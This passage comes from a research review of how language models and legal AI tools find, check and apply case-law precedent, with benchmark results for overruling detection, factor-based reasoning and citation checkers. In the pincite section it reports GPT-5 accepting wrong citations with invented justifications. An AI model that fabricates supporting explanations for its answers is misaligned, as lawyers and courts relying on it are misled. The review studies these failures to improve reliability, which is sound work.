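GPT-5 named every overruled case in 82% of the judgments since 1954, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of the older ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only from 75% for the newest group to 65% for the oldest. The oldest group has 17 pairs, so 35% is 6 correct answers and 65% is 11. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to old-fashioned legal language and citation styles. The models may also have remembered some recent cases from training, since later texts often discuss famous overrulings and a model could name the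 case without finding it in the judgment.

Every judgment in the test contained an explicit overruling, which made the test easier in one way than a lawyer's task. It also meant that the test did not measure how often a model wrongly identifies a valid precedent as overruled. All five models are from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them with stronger ones, so the scores are better evidence of the kinds of error models make than of current error rates.

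### Less explicit treatment

Most later decisions do something milder than overrule a precedent. A court may criticise it, decline to extend it or distinguish it, and a lawyer has to know which. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave models 239 examples of a US court discussing an earlier case and asked them to choose among five kinds of treatment, such as "invalidated" and "limited or distinguished". Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 79.1% correct.

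That score is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65%. That answer was acceptable for 156 of the 239 examples. More important for a lawyer, Gemini found only 21 of the 30 precedents that a court had invalidated. The 30 include cases in which the later court only reported that another court had overruled the precedent.

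One model misread how a later court treated *Kail v. Heckler*, a 1984 Ninth Circuit decision. The court rejected a claimant's overly broad reading of *Kail*, but the model concluded that the court had narrowed *Kail* itself. The paper is inconsistent about whether the models read whole judgments or only the paragraphs on the earlier case. This affects how hard the task was, because Demir and Canbaz found examples in which a footnote alone determined the answer.

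Newer models with search tools have done no worse on questions about whether a rule is still good law than on other questions. Drozdov and colleagues tested 13 models, all released in 2026, on 413 research questions, 66 of which depended on whether a rule was still good law. The models got 28.7% of those 66 fully right on average, compared with about 27% of all questions. Every model did worse on the 116 questions that required reconciling several authorities, some of them in conflict. The average there was 20.4%, compared with 29.9% on the rest. In the Ohio example, a model might learn that the 2012 panel decision is no longer good law and still not know how to rank the other four decisions on the federal claim.

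Without search tools, the share of fully correct answers in that test fell by 22.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 4.8's share fell from 42.9% to 8.7%. In *CaseFacts*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) asked an older model, GPT-4o, to judge whether everyday statements about the law were supported, refuted or overruled, and to name the US Supreme Court cases that settled the matter. GPT-4o did worse with an unrestricted web search than without one, and the search often returned loosely related cases. The results are compatible because Drozdov and colleagues used stronger models and gave them a dedicated case-law search.

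*CaseFacts* is a weaker test of overruling in particular. Only 43 of its 500 test statements are in the "overruled" class. The researchers found them by having a model look for contradictions between cases and then checking the newer case's outcome, such as "reversed" or "remanded". Those words describe what happened to the judgment under appeal, not to an older precedent. In *Payne*, for example, the Supreme Court overruled two of its own decisions while upholding the judgment below. Human reviewers later accepted 74% of the "overruled" statements they examined, compared with about 90% of the others.

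### Errors about rank and date in research tools

The tools that Magesh and colleagues tested in 2024 had access to large legal collections but still made errors that the filter would have caught.

Westlaw's tool reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed *Millbrook v. United States*, a US Supreme Court decision on federal law. A state court cannot do that, and the Nebraska case does not cite *Millbrook*. A program with a chart of which courts can reverse which others could have rejected the claim without reading either judgment.

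Westlaw's tool also reported a Ninth Circuit ruling that the state takes clients' property if it uses the interest on their pooled funds for charity. A panel had held this, but the full court overruled it. A lawyer who searched for the panel's opinion would have found a real decision that supported the tool's answer, just as the 2012 panel decision supports the gym member in the Ohio example.

Lexis+ AI told a user that police may search a car for a driver's wallet if the driver cannot produce identification. It attributed this rule to *Arturo D.*, a California case, and cited *People v. Lopez* as support, but *Lopez* overruled *Arturo D.* on this point. The search had found the right case, but the tool misused it. A court usually has to state a rule before overruling it, and a passage that contains only that statement can look like support for the rule.

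Another question concerned the Family and Medical Leave Act, which protects workers who take leave. Lexis+ AI answered that the Eleventh Circuit had not settled what a worker must prove about the employer's motive for retaliating. It treated *Lapham v. Walgreen*, the circuit's controlling decision, as conflicting with two older lower-court rulings of equal weight. The search found the binding case here too, but the tool did not apply the rule that a trial judge's 2019 ruling cannot unsettle a later decision of the appeals court.

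Ask Practical Law AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current law, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in *Dobbs*. The tool cited three articles that all discuss the change, including one with "the Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

A wrong answer can also become right when the law changes. The same tool answered that people under domestic-violence restraining orders can be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit. Magesh and colleagues rightly counted this as false in spring 2024, because the article the tool cited reported that the Fifth Circuit had struck down the federal ban on gun possession by people under such orders. That June, the US Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit and upheld the ban. Graders therefore have to set a date for each question, as Drozdov and colleagues did by telling models to answer as of a stated day.

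### What a citator flag leaves out

A tool could in principle avoid most errors about overruled cases by consulting a citator. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* describes a team that lacked one. The team considered a search of all state and federal case law for defence lawyers but decided it would be too unreliable without information about which cases were still good law. They cite an estimate that appeals courts later reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. Their tool instead searches past briefs and office documents, including alerts about overturned cases.

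Citators also make mistakes. Demir and Canbaz cite comparisons published in 2000 and 2018, which found that the major services missed or mislabelled a substantial share of negative treatments. Their own dataset includes ten citations that a citator had wrongly flagged as negative.

Courts overrule particular points of law, but a flag applies to a whole case, so even an accurate flag doesn't show which points were overruled. A red flag in Westlaw's KeyCite means only that at least one of the case's legal rulings is no longer good law.

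Suppose the Ohio Supreme Court's 2009 decision also held that customers have four years to sue, and that in 2022 the court overruled only that part. KeyCite would give the 2009 decision a red flag. A tool that discarded every red-flagged case would lose the ruling on warning signs, which still binds the judge in Columbus. It might then rely on the Sixth Circuit's 2005 prediction, which could have no flag if the Ohio judges never mentioned it, and reach the wrong answer.

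Hiding flagged cases causes a different problem if the tool still uses information from them, as Magesh and colleagues suspect Westlaw's tool did. The reader then sees the outdated rule but not the flag warning that it is no longer good law.

A positive citator symbol can also mislead. Lexis+ AI described *Casey* as good law and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which had a positive symbol in Shepard's. The symbol was accurate for *Reynolds*, but the tool was relying on the account of *Casey* in *Reynolds*, which a lawyer would have had to check separately.

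## Can a model apply a precedent correctly to new facts?

Suppose a model has found *Dunn v. Harbor Baths*, stated its holding accurately and confirmed that it is good law and binds the Boston judge. The model still has to work out whether the decision governs this gym. The facts of two cases never match exactly, so it must decide which differences matter. Researchers have tested this in different ways, and their results appear to conflict. In one study, the best of six models correctly listed the important differences between two cases only a third of the time. In another, GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while federal judges did so about half the time.

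### Following, distinguishing and arguing by analogy

A judge follows a precedent when the new facts fit its holding, but may distinguish it if they also differ from the earlier case in an important way, for example because a manager knew the locks were broken.

An argument by analogy extends a precedent to facts outside its holding. Suppose the thief took a coat from an open rack in the gym's hallway. *Dunn* was about lockers, but the gym can argue that the rack was also free and stood under the same sign, so the same reasons apply. The judge may accept this argument but does not have to.

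### A decision as a ranking of reasons

Computer scientists have tried since the 1980s to state precisely how lawyers compare cases. HYPO, an early program by Kevin Ashley, compared trade secret disputes by the kinds of facts that help one side or the other. CATO, which Vincent Aleven built to teach law students to argue from cases, reduced these to 26 factors, each a typical pattern of facts that favours one side. For example, "the plaintiff adopted security measures" favours the plaintiff, and "the information could be learned by reverse-engineering" favours the defendant.

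In most disputes each side has some factors in its favour, so listing them does not settle who should win. The philosopher John Horty proposed in 2011 that when a court rules for one side, it ranks the reason it gives above all the factors on the other side. Later courts may add to this ranking but must not contradict it.

Suppose the *Dunn* judgment also recorded that the bath had a security camera and that nobody was at the front desk. The camera favours the bath and the empty desk favours the bather. The court gave only the free lockers and the sign as its reason, so its decision produces this ranking:

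free lockers + warning sign > empty desk

The table applies it to three gyms.

| Gym | Factors for the gym | Factors for the member | Can the judge rule for the member? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Free lockers, sign | Empty desk | No |
| B | Free lockers, sign | Empty desk, manager knew the locks were broken | Yes, by distinguishing *Dunn* |
| C | Sign, camera (lockers rented out) | Empty desk | Yes, because *Dunn* does not apply |

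A ruling for the member at Gym A would give the empty desk more weight than the free lockers and the sign, but the court in *Dunn* did the opposite. The missing camera makes no difference because the court did not rely on it.

At Gym B, the judge can rank the manager's knowledge above the free lockers and the sign without contradicting *Dunn*, where nobody knew of any broken locks. The judge may also decide that the manager's knowledge does not outweigh them and rule for the gym. The model shows only that *Dunn* permits either ruling.

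Gym C has the sign but not the free lockers. The court in *Dunn* held that the two together outweighed the empty desk, but it did not hold that the sign alone outweighed anything.

In general, write R for the reason the earlier court gave and L for the loser's factors in that case. In the new case, write W for the factors that favour the same side as the earlier winner and M for those on the other side. The earlier decision binds the later court if

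R ⊆ W and M ⊆ L

In words, the whole of the old reason is present, and the other side has nothing new.

The hard part is deciding what goes into this calculation. Any new factor for the losing side frees the judge from the precedent, so the outcome depends on what counts as a factor. A lawyer for the member at Gym A would look for one, perhaps by arguing that a gym charges for membership and a public bath does not. The calculation also depends on the reason the earlier court gave, and lawyers may disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about holdings.

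### Can models find the differences that matter?

Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026) tested models on comparisons of this kind in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*. They described each case by the names of four of CATO's trade secret factors, each marked as favouring the plaintiff or the defendant. Each task had 253 pairs of cases. One program generated the pairs, and another applied fixed rules to work out the right answers.

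The first task was to list every distinction between a new case and a precedent. A distinction is a factor that makes the precedent a worse match for the new case. Either it helped the side that won the precedent and is missing from the new case, or it helps the side that lost and appears only in the new case. Gym A's missing camera and Gym B's broken locks would both count.

The second task was to judge how a lawyer could use one given distinction. For this, the models also received a chart that links each factor to broader concerns, such as whether the defendant had notice that the information was confidential, and links those concerns to the main issues in a trade secret case. Some links are strong and others weak. A weak link does not count if the same case contains an opposing factor with a strong link to the same concern.

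A lawyer can emphasise a distinction if the other case has nothing else that supports the same concern for the same side, and can downplay it if the other case does. A lawyer can sometimes do both with the same factor, because a factor may support several concerns.

The third task was to list all the significant distinctions, meaning those that a lawyer can emphasise and the opponent cannot downplay.

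The paper gives an example in which a company sues a former employee for stealing a trade secret. The company had no security measures and had waived the employee's confidentiality agreement, but the employee knew the information was confidential. In the precedent, another company lost because it had no security measures. The employee's knowledge distinguishes the new case because it helps the plaintiff and was not a fact in the precedent. The distinction is significant because nothing in the precedent suggested that the defendant had notice of confidentiality. The waiver is not a distinction, because it helps the defendant, and the defendant already won in the precedent.

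| Model | List the distinctions | Judge one distinction | List the significant ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.1% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 100% | 78.7% | 34.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.1% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 100% | 30.0% | 0% |

The scoring accounts for part of the fall in the last column. An answer to the third task earned credit only if the whole list was right, so a model that misjudged one distinction scored the same as one that misjudged them all. The example that Zhang and colleagues examine most closely had four distinctions. A model that judges each one correctly 78.7% of the time, as Qwen3 did with reasoning, would get all four right about 38% of the time if its errors were independent, which is close to Qwen3's actual score of 34%. The same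 calculation gives 72% for GPT-5, but it scored 23%, so it seems to have had real trouble carrying out all the steps together.

A distinction is not significant if the other case has alternative support for any one of the concerns or issues above it in the chart, so a model that overlooks a single connection can get the answer wrong. In the same example, gpt-oss-120b decided that the two sides' identical products were a significant distinction because it missed that the defendant in the precedent had used invasive techniques, which also supported that issue.

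Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the models reasoned longer on answers they got wrong, and suggest that models fall into unproductive loops. On the second task, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 reasoning tokens for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. A simpler explanation is that hard questions cause both long reasoning and mistakes, as they do for people. The pattern was also less consistent than the paper claims, since Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly fewer tokens on its wrong answers in both harder tasks. Comparing the two versions of Qwen3 gives better evidence about the value of reasoning, and the version that reasoned did far better.

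### What the symbolic test leaves out

The models in this test received factors that someone had already identified and sorted by which side they favored, rather than judgments or witness statements. The test therefore skips the step in which a lawyer decides the legal significance of the facts. It covers only trade secret law, and all the models date from 2025.

The test cases do not include the court's reason either. Each precedent consists of its factors and the winning side, so a factor that the court ignored counts as much as one it relied on. Gym A's missing camera would be a distinction in this test, although under Horty's account it would not free the judge from following the precedent. The test therefore measures whether models can argue that two cases are alike or different, not whether they can tell when a precedent binds.

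Exact scoring also assumes one correct answer. The fixed rules provide one here, but a lawyer might reasonably call a distinction important even though the chart offers a way to downplay it. Zhang and colleagues think models may look better on ordinary legal writing because they can adapt arguments they have seen before, which would hide the weakness. Models may also reason better about cases in prose because their training consisted mostly of prose.

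### Do models recognise factors in ordinary writing?

Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, studied the step the symbolic test skipped. They had a language model write short passages about business disputes, most of them built around one of the 26 factors. In one passage, a company keeps its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls, which matches the factor "no security measures". They gave the passages to three small open models and recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

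For each factor, they trained a simple classifier to detect from these numbers whether the factor was present. On passages it had not seen, the classifier ranked those with the factor above those without it almost perfectly for all 26 factors in all three models, never scoring below 0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Zhang and Ashley also broke the activations down into thousands of features. The best single feature for each factor scored about 0.95 on average, and the best five together scored almost 0.99, while five chosen at random scored 0.53 to 0.58. Developers might therefore be able to check whether a model's activations reflect a particular factor in a client's story.

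But a classifier that counted words and word pairs, without using a language model, did nearly as well. The information is in the models, but it may only reflect the wording of the passages. The hardest test would be telling apart factors that use similar words but have different legal meanings, such as "could be reverse-engineered" and "was reverse-engineered" in CATO. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature appears to have been the best indicator of both, though the other two models had a different feature for each factor. The passages were also two to four sentences long, while a real case file may mention a factor once in a hundred pages.

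### Models and judges decide the same cases

A more direct test is to give a model a case that a group of judges has also heard. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) describes an experiment in which 31 US federal judges heard a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers independently varied how strongly the precedent supported the trial court's decision and how sympathetic the defendant was. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more.

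The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rate at which they upheld the conviction differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and other legal and policy points but not the defendant's character.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-4o. Unlike the judges, it was strongly affected by the precedent and not by sympathy, as law students had been. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make it behave more like the judges, but none worked. A later version of the paper, *Judge AI* (2026), includes one of GPT-4o's decisions. The defendant argued that he had not specifically directed his help towards the army's war crimes. GPT-4o upheld his conviction by citing an earlier appeal decision, *Šainović*, which held that the law did not require specific direction.

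A war crimes appeal is an unusual case, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated the comparison with a car accident case. Klerman and Spamann (2022) had used the case in an experiment with 61 federal judges, reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*. A driver seriously injured his friend, whose losses for pain and suffering came to $750,000. Kansas limits such damages to $250,000 and Nebraska has no limit, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied.

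The judge sat in either Wyoming or South Dakota, which decide differently which state's law applies. Wyoming's rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers designed the materials so that the state where both friends lived would meet that standard.

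| Court | Accident in Kansas, both live in Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, both live in Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas law, $250,000 | Nebraska law, $750,000 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska law, $750,000 | Kansas law, $250,000 |

Klerman and Spamann also varied which of the friends was more sympathetic, for instance by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer. The judges had 50 minutes, the findings of fact, a legal memorandum from each side and the full text of every authority the memoranda cited.

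GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time. The judges chose it 52% of the time, barely above chance, and a few older models without reasoning did slightly worse than the judges. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic friend.

GPT-5's perfect score covers only one problem with eight variations, and its repeated answers all come from the same model, whereas the 61 judges are separate decision-makers. The score is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-5 would handle a different problem.

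### Is it an error to depart from the rule?

Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, as Klerman and Spamann did, but they doubt that every departure is one. A standard such as South Dakota's gives judges some discretion, and a judge who chose the other state may have been using that discretion. Legal realism, a long tradition in American legal thought, also holds that judges depart from rules for moral and policy reasons. On this view, some departures help the law develop and keep public support, and a judge who never made them would do harm.

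Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes an earlier comment by Posner and his co-author that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength". She was amused by their argument that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals because it decided cases as students do. The argument assumes that the professionals' decisions were better, which is the point in dispute. Posner made the same argument by asking "Would you want law students to be judges?" in an April 2026 lecture, described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

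The car accident case gives little support to the defence that the judges set the law aside to be fair to the people in front of them, because their decisions did not vary with sympathy. The judges in the war crimes case did respond to sympathy, but they left it out of their reasons, so an appeal court could not have reviewed whether it was a good ground for the decision.

The defence is also weaker for most people who would use a model to apply a precedent. A lower-court judge cannot set aside a binding decision because its result seems unfair. A lawyer or self-represented litigant first needs to know what the law requires, and can then decide whether to argue for an exception. A model that follows precedent strictly is useful to all of them, provided it also notices when the facts allow the court to distinguish the precedent.

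### Why the results conflict less than they seem to

The car accident problem supplied the law and required very little weighing. In Wyoming, the judge had to find the place of the accident and apply that state's law. One fact was also enough in South Dakota, although its standard sounds harder, because the supplied authorities pointed to the state where both friends lived. There were only two possible answers. In Horty's terms, the precedents had already ranked the reasons, and nothing in the new case was intended to change that ranking.

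Zhang and colleagues also gave the models all the rules they needed, but no single fact decided the answer. For each possible distinction, the models had to weigh up to eight factors using a chart of strong and weak connections, and then report the complete list. A model could easily be perfect on the first kind of problem and poor on the second. GPT-5 was in both studies, so a difference between models does not explain the gap.

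Neither study shows what happens when competent lawyers disagree about the answer. Posner and Saran cite work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who asked models which side should win in legal disputes. Some models answered the same question inconsistently in up to half of the cases, even with the setting that is supposed to remove random variation.

### How easily a better argument sways a model

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, examined what persuades a model in disputes of this kind. They used 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models, acting as advocates, wrote arguments for each side. Twenty set-ups of the same or other models then acted as judges. Each judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written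 by different advocates who were randomly assigned to the sides.

If a judge model decided only on the merits, each advocate would win about half the time, because each was equally likely to have the better case. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from this as

persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the score is 50/200, or 0.25.

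Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on which model was the judge. The average was 60% to 63% with the large commercial models as judges and 64% to 70% with the large open-weight ones. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won about two thirds of the time with Gemini 3 Pro as judge and about 90% with one version of DeepSeek. The averages slightly overstate the effect because the formula counts whichever advocate won more often in a pair as the stronger one. With about 100 trials per pair, even a judge that decided by coin toss would average 54%.

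A low persuadability score is not always a good sign. GPT-5 nano, a small model, was among the least persuadable when it did little reasoning. Suttle and Lillis warn that a judge model can look independent because it cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one. Judges should also be somewhat persuadable, since one who never changed her mind would not be giving the parties a hearing. Human judges presumably respond to good advocacy too, so these figures do not show that models are worse than human judges.

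In one version of the test, the advocates also received a summary of the lawyers' arguments from the real case. If the stronger advocates won by thinking of better points, the summary should have narrowed the gap. But for nearly every judge model, the average win rate differed by less than three percentage points between the versions. Much of the stronger advocates' advantage may therefore come from presentation.

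This matters for precedent because each side in a hard case will describe the earlier decisions in its own favour. The judge models in this test saw the advocates' arguments but not the decisions, so they could not check an advocate's account of a case against its text. Models often accept a user's false premise about a case, and they could accept one from a well-written brief too.

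## Can software catch a bad citation before a court does?

Developers have built several programs that can look up the decisions a brief cites, which the judge models in the persuasion test could not do. The simplest ones look up a reference in an index. Others read the judgment and decide whether it supports the claim in the brief, which is much harder.

### Looking up the reference

Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs CourtListener, offers developers a free citation lookup service. Lissner (2024) announced it in *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API*, with a database of nearly ten million citations. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* now lists 18.1 million.

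A program called eyecite first scans up to about 50 pages of text for anything in the form of a volume, a reporter and a page, and corrects common slips, such as "576 US 644" for "576 U.S. 644". The service then searches the database for each reference and returns one of four main results.

| Result | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Found | One decision matches | 576 U.S. 644, which is *Obergefell v. Hodges* |
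| Several matches | The abbreviation fits more than one reporter | 1 H. 150, which fits a page in an Ohio series and one in a Hawaii series |
| Unknown reporter | No such series exists | 33 Umbrella 422 |
| Not found | The reporter is real, but the database has no match | 1 U.S. 200 |

A "not found" result can mean that the case does not exist or that CourtListener lacks it. Liu and colleagues ran the lookup on 27,949 citations from briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. It failed to find 2,854, about one in ten. Most of the missing citations used numbers that Westlaw or Lexis assigns to decisions, such as "2006 WL 644442".

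A reference can also lead to a real case whose name differs from the one in the brief. One lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. A checker therefore has to compare names too, even though lawyers abbreviate them in many ways.

The commercial checker CiteCheck AI looks up references in CourtListener and requires the case names to be at least 80% similar. In LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025), the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi uploaded the filing from *Mata v. Avianca*, and the tool flagged every invented case in about 50 seconds. When he added fake citations to one of his own old briefs, the tool caught them but also flagged real cases that had only a Westlaw number, with the same message. It rejected another real decision because the brief used "U.S. Dep't of Justice" and the database spelled the name out,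 making the names only 71.7% similar.

Ambrogi was content with these false alarms because he preferred a cautious tool. His trial is one of the few independent tests of a commercial checker, but it covered only two documents, too few to estimate an error rate.

### Checking the quotation

A plain text search can miss a genuine quotation because lawyers shorten quotations with ellipses and change words in brackets. *GRACE* (2026), a project that built questions and answers about Canadian legislation, had a similar problem. Its model often joined the opening words of a provision to the relevant sub-paragraph and left out the text between them. These quotations were fair, but a plain search would have classed them as fabricated.

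The researchers graded how closely each quotation matched the source text. An identical passage ranked highest, followed by one that differed only in spacing or formatting, then one that differed in details such as closing punctuation. They also accepted a quotation assembled from separate fragments if every fragment appeared word for word. They discarded questions whose quotations matched only in part or not at all.

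A checker that accepts quotations assembled from fragments can also miss an omission that reverses the meaning. Suppose the court in *Dunn v. Harbor Baths* wrote that the bath "is not liable for the theft". A brief could quote this as "is … liable for the theft", and the checker would pass it because both fragments appear in the opinion. The checker should at least show the reader what the ellipsis replaced.

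### Princeton's test of automated checkers

Liu and colleagues, whose drafting experiment measured how often ChatGPT models invent cases, also built LePhantomCite, a benchmark for detecting such errors. They cut 245 of the older appeal briefs into passages, kept 1,000 passages and put errors into half of them. They added 300 statements of case holdings that language models had written for Dahl and colleagues' study, checked them against Westlaw and found only 42 accurate. About a quarter of the benchmark's citations (1,107 of 4,499) contain an error.

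Liu and colleagues tested five models in two ways. Without search, a model judged each passage from memory. As an agent, it could take up to 30 steps per passage, such as looking up a reference in CourtListener, opening a judgment, searching its text or searching the web. After each step, it updated a written record of which citations were correct, wrong or still unresolved. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Opus 4.8 and similar tools.

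| Model | Recall with search | Precision with search | Recall without | Precision without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.4% | 40.8% | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 16.9% | 43.5% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.0% | 28.9% | 31.5% | 45.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 55.1% | 21.1% | 30.7% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.1% | 12.0% | 35.1% | 14.6% |

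Search raised recall for all five models but lowered precision for three. GPT-5 found the most errors, but about three in five of its flags were wrong. About three in four of Claude Code's flags were right, but it missed more than a third of the errors. Claude Code had the best F1, 68.8 against 55.0 for GPT-5, but F1 gives recall and precision equal weight. A lawyer who fears a sanction might prefer GPT-5 because it misses fewer errors, despite its additional false alarms.

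The next table gives recall for each type of error, with search.

| Error | How the researchers made it | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | Used a made-up reporter with a random volume and page | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Wrong case name | Swapped the name or the reference for another case's | 100% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Altered quotation | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95.2% | 78.6% | 71.7% |
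| Misrepresented content | Changed the stated holding, or used a model's false summary | 83.2% | 60.3% | 66.4% |
| Wrong pincite | Changed the page to an earlier one in the same decision | 52.8% | 18.9% | 3.6% |

The perfect scores in the first row come from an easy version of the problem. The fake references name reporters that do not exist, such as "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", so no real case could have them. When ChatGPT invented *Varghese*, it used a real volume of a real reporter. If a checker cannot find a reference like that, it has to determine whether the case is fake or missing from the database.

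The test set also contained 132 real citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 as hallucinated, GPT-5 flagged 33, and Claude Code flagged 14. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the rest through other sources. For one decision with only a Westlaw number, it found a federal court document that cited the same number. Such a match is reasonable evidence that a case exists, but not proof, because invented cases such as *Varghese* also get into court documents.

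GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per passage, although half of the passages contain two citations or fewer. It reached the 30-step limit in 29.5% of passages and repeated an identical lookup in 39.7%. Running out of steps caused 36.7% of the missed errors that Liu and colleagues examined, and failures such as stopping early or giving the answer in the wrong format caused another 30.6%. Whole briefs would be harder, since the longest one the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations.

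The GPT-5 agent also found more than ten human mistakes in the original briefs, including "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe* and a citation to volume 216 of a reporter instead of volume 276. A checker can therefore help even a lawyer who never uses a language model to draft.

### The right case, the wrong page

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor pincite results to missing page numbers. Many free copies of judgments don't show where each page of the printed reporter begins, and 19.9% of the judgments that the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. GPT-5's 52.8% is also uncertain by about 16 percentage points either way, and an earlier summary of the study gave 18.2%.

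Missing page numbers cannot be the whole explanation. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave models the text of the cited page, and they still accepted many wrong pages. The study used about 2,000 real citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs, and tested 14 set-ups of GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Verma left some citations unchanged, pointed some to a different case, and pointed others to the wrong page of the right case.

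The models caught 93% to 100% of citations when the correct case was replaced with an unrelated one, and 74% to 93% when it was replaced with another case cited in the same opinion. When the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

One citation gave page 364 as the source for a court's remark that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the page to 371, which discusses competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation with the explanation that the page "explicitly says" something similar, though it does not. About two thirds of the wrong acceptances that Verma examined came with a similarly invented justification, so a lawyer cannot rely on the model's explanation as a second check.

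When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a citation with a quotation, the quoted words were missing from that page 92% of the time. An ordinary text search would have caught most of these errors. It makes sense to run the search first and give the model only the questions that a search cannot answer.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt that told the models to check that the quoted words and the specific claim were on the page. With it, GPT-5 caught 69% of the wrong pages in court opinions, up from 56%, but its false alarms on sound citations rose from 12% to 17%. Verma concludes that the instruction made the models more likely to flag any citation, not better at telling good citations from bad. That fits most of the models, but not Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 52%, up from 37%, while its false alarms rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%.

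Three legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels on 84% to 88% of a small sample, so some of the "wrong" pages may support the claim, and some of the models' apparent errors may be correct.

### Does the judgment support the claim?

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested whether models can check a specific claim against a whole judgment. Its benchmark, PARCEL, uses short bracketed notes like those in CaseHOLD. A language model wrote 849 accurate notes about 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court, then produced false versions, which brought the total to 3,396. Half of the notes contradict the judgment, and a quarter add something it does not contain.

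Seven models each received the full judgment and one note, and had to label the note "supported", "refuted" or "not found". Gemini 3 Flash did best, getting 97% right, and Llama 3.3 70B did worst, getting 81%. The table shows how often, on average, the seven models classified each kind of false note correctly.

| Kind of false note | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Changes a condition, such as "if" to "regardless of" | 97% |
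| Reverses the outcome | 96% |
| Swaps a name or statute for another in the judgment | 91% |
| Credits the dissent's view to the majority, or the reverse | 86% |
| Adds a plausible detail, such as the length of a sentence | 81% |
| Says the court declined to address an argument that it never mentioned | 80% |
| Adds a precedent that the judgment does not cite | 72% |

The models detected contradictions more reliably than unsupported additions. On average, they accepted 4.3% of the contradictory notes as supported, compared with 15.4% of the notes with added material. Llama 3.3 70B accepted almost half of the notes with added material. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 3.5% of all false notes and rejected hardly any true ones.

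That result is impressive, but it may overstate Gemini 3 Flash's ability. The model extracted the sample notes from real briefs and seems to have written the test notes too, which may have made them easier for it to judge. Some of the labels are also debatable. One note described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The judgment gave only the section number of that offence, so the note counted as "not found", although a lawyer would probably accept it.

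All seven models failed on only 8 notes, but at least three failed on 290. Demir and Canbaz suggest combining models. This also reduced errors when Demir required two models to agree on a holding.

PARCEL's best scores are far above Verma's because the task is different. In PARCEL, the model has the whole judgment, and most of the false notes conflict with its text. Verma's model has only one page on a related subject and has to recognize that the page doesn't fully support the claim. Neither test checks whether the supporting statement is part of the holding, so a checker could pass both and still approve a citation to dicta.

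Commercial products also offer to check whether a source supports a claim. According to LawSites' *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025), Clearbrief's report flags missing cases, formatting errors and low "semantic scores", which can indicate that a source does not support the writer's claim. The product doesn't generate text, so it cannot invent a justification as GPT-5 did. But if the score measures closeness of meaning, it probably shares the weakness Verma found. For example, the passage in *Jones v. Goodman* that sets out the defendants' argument closely resembles the claim that the court accepted that argument.

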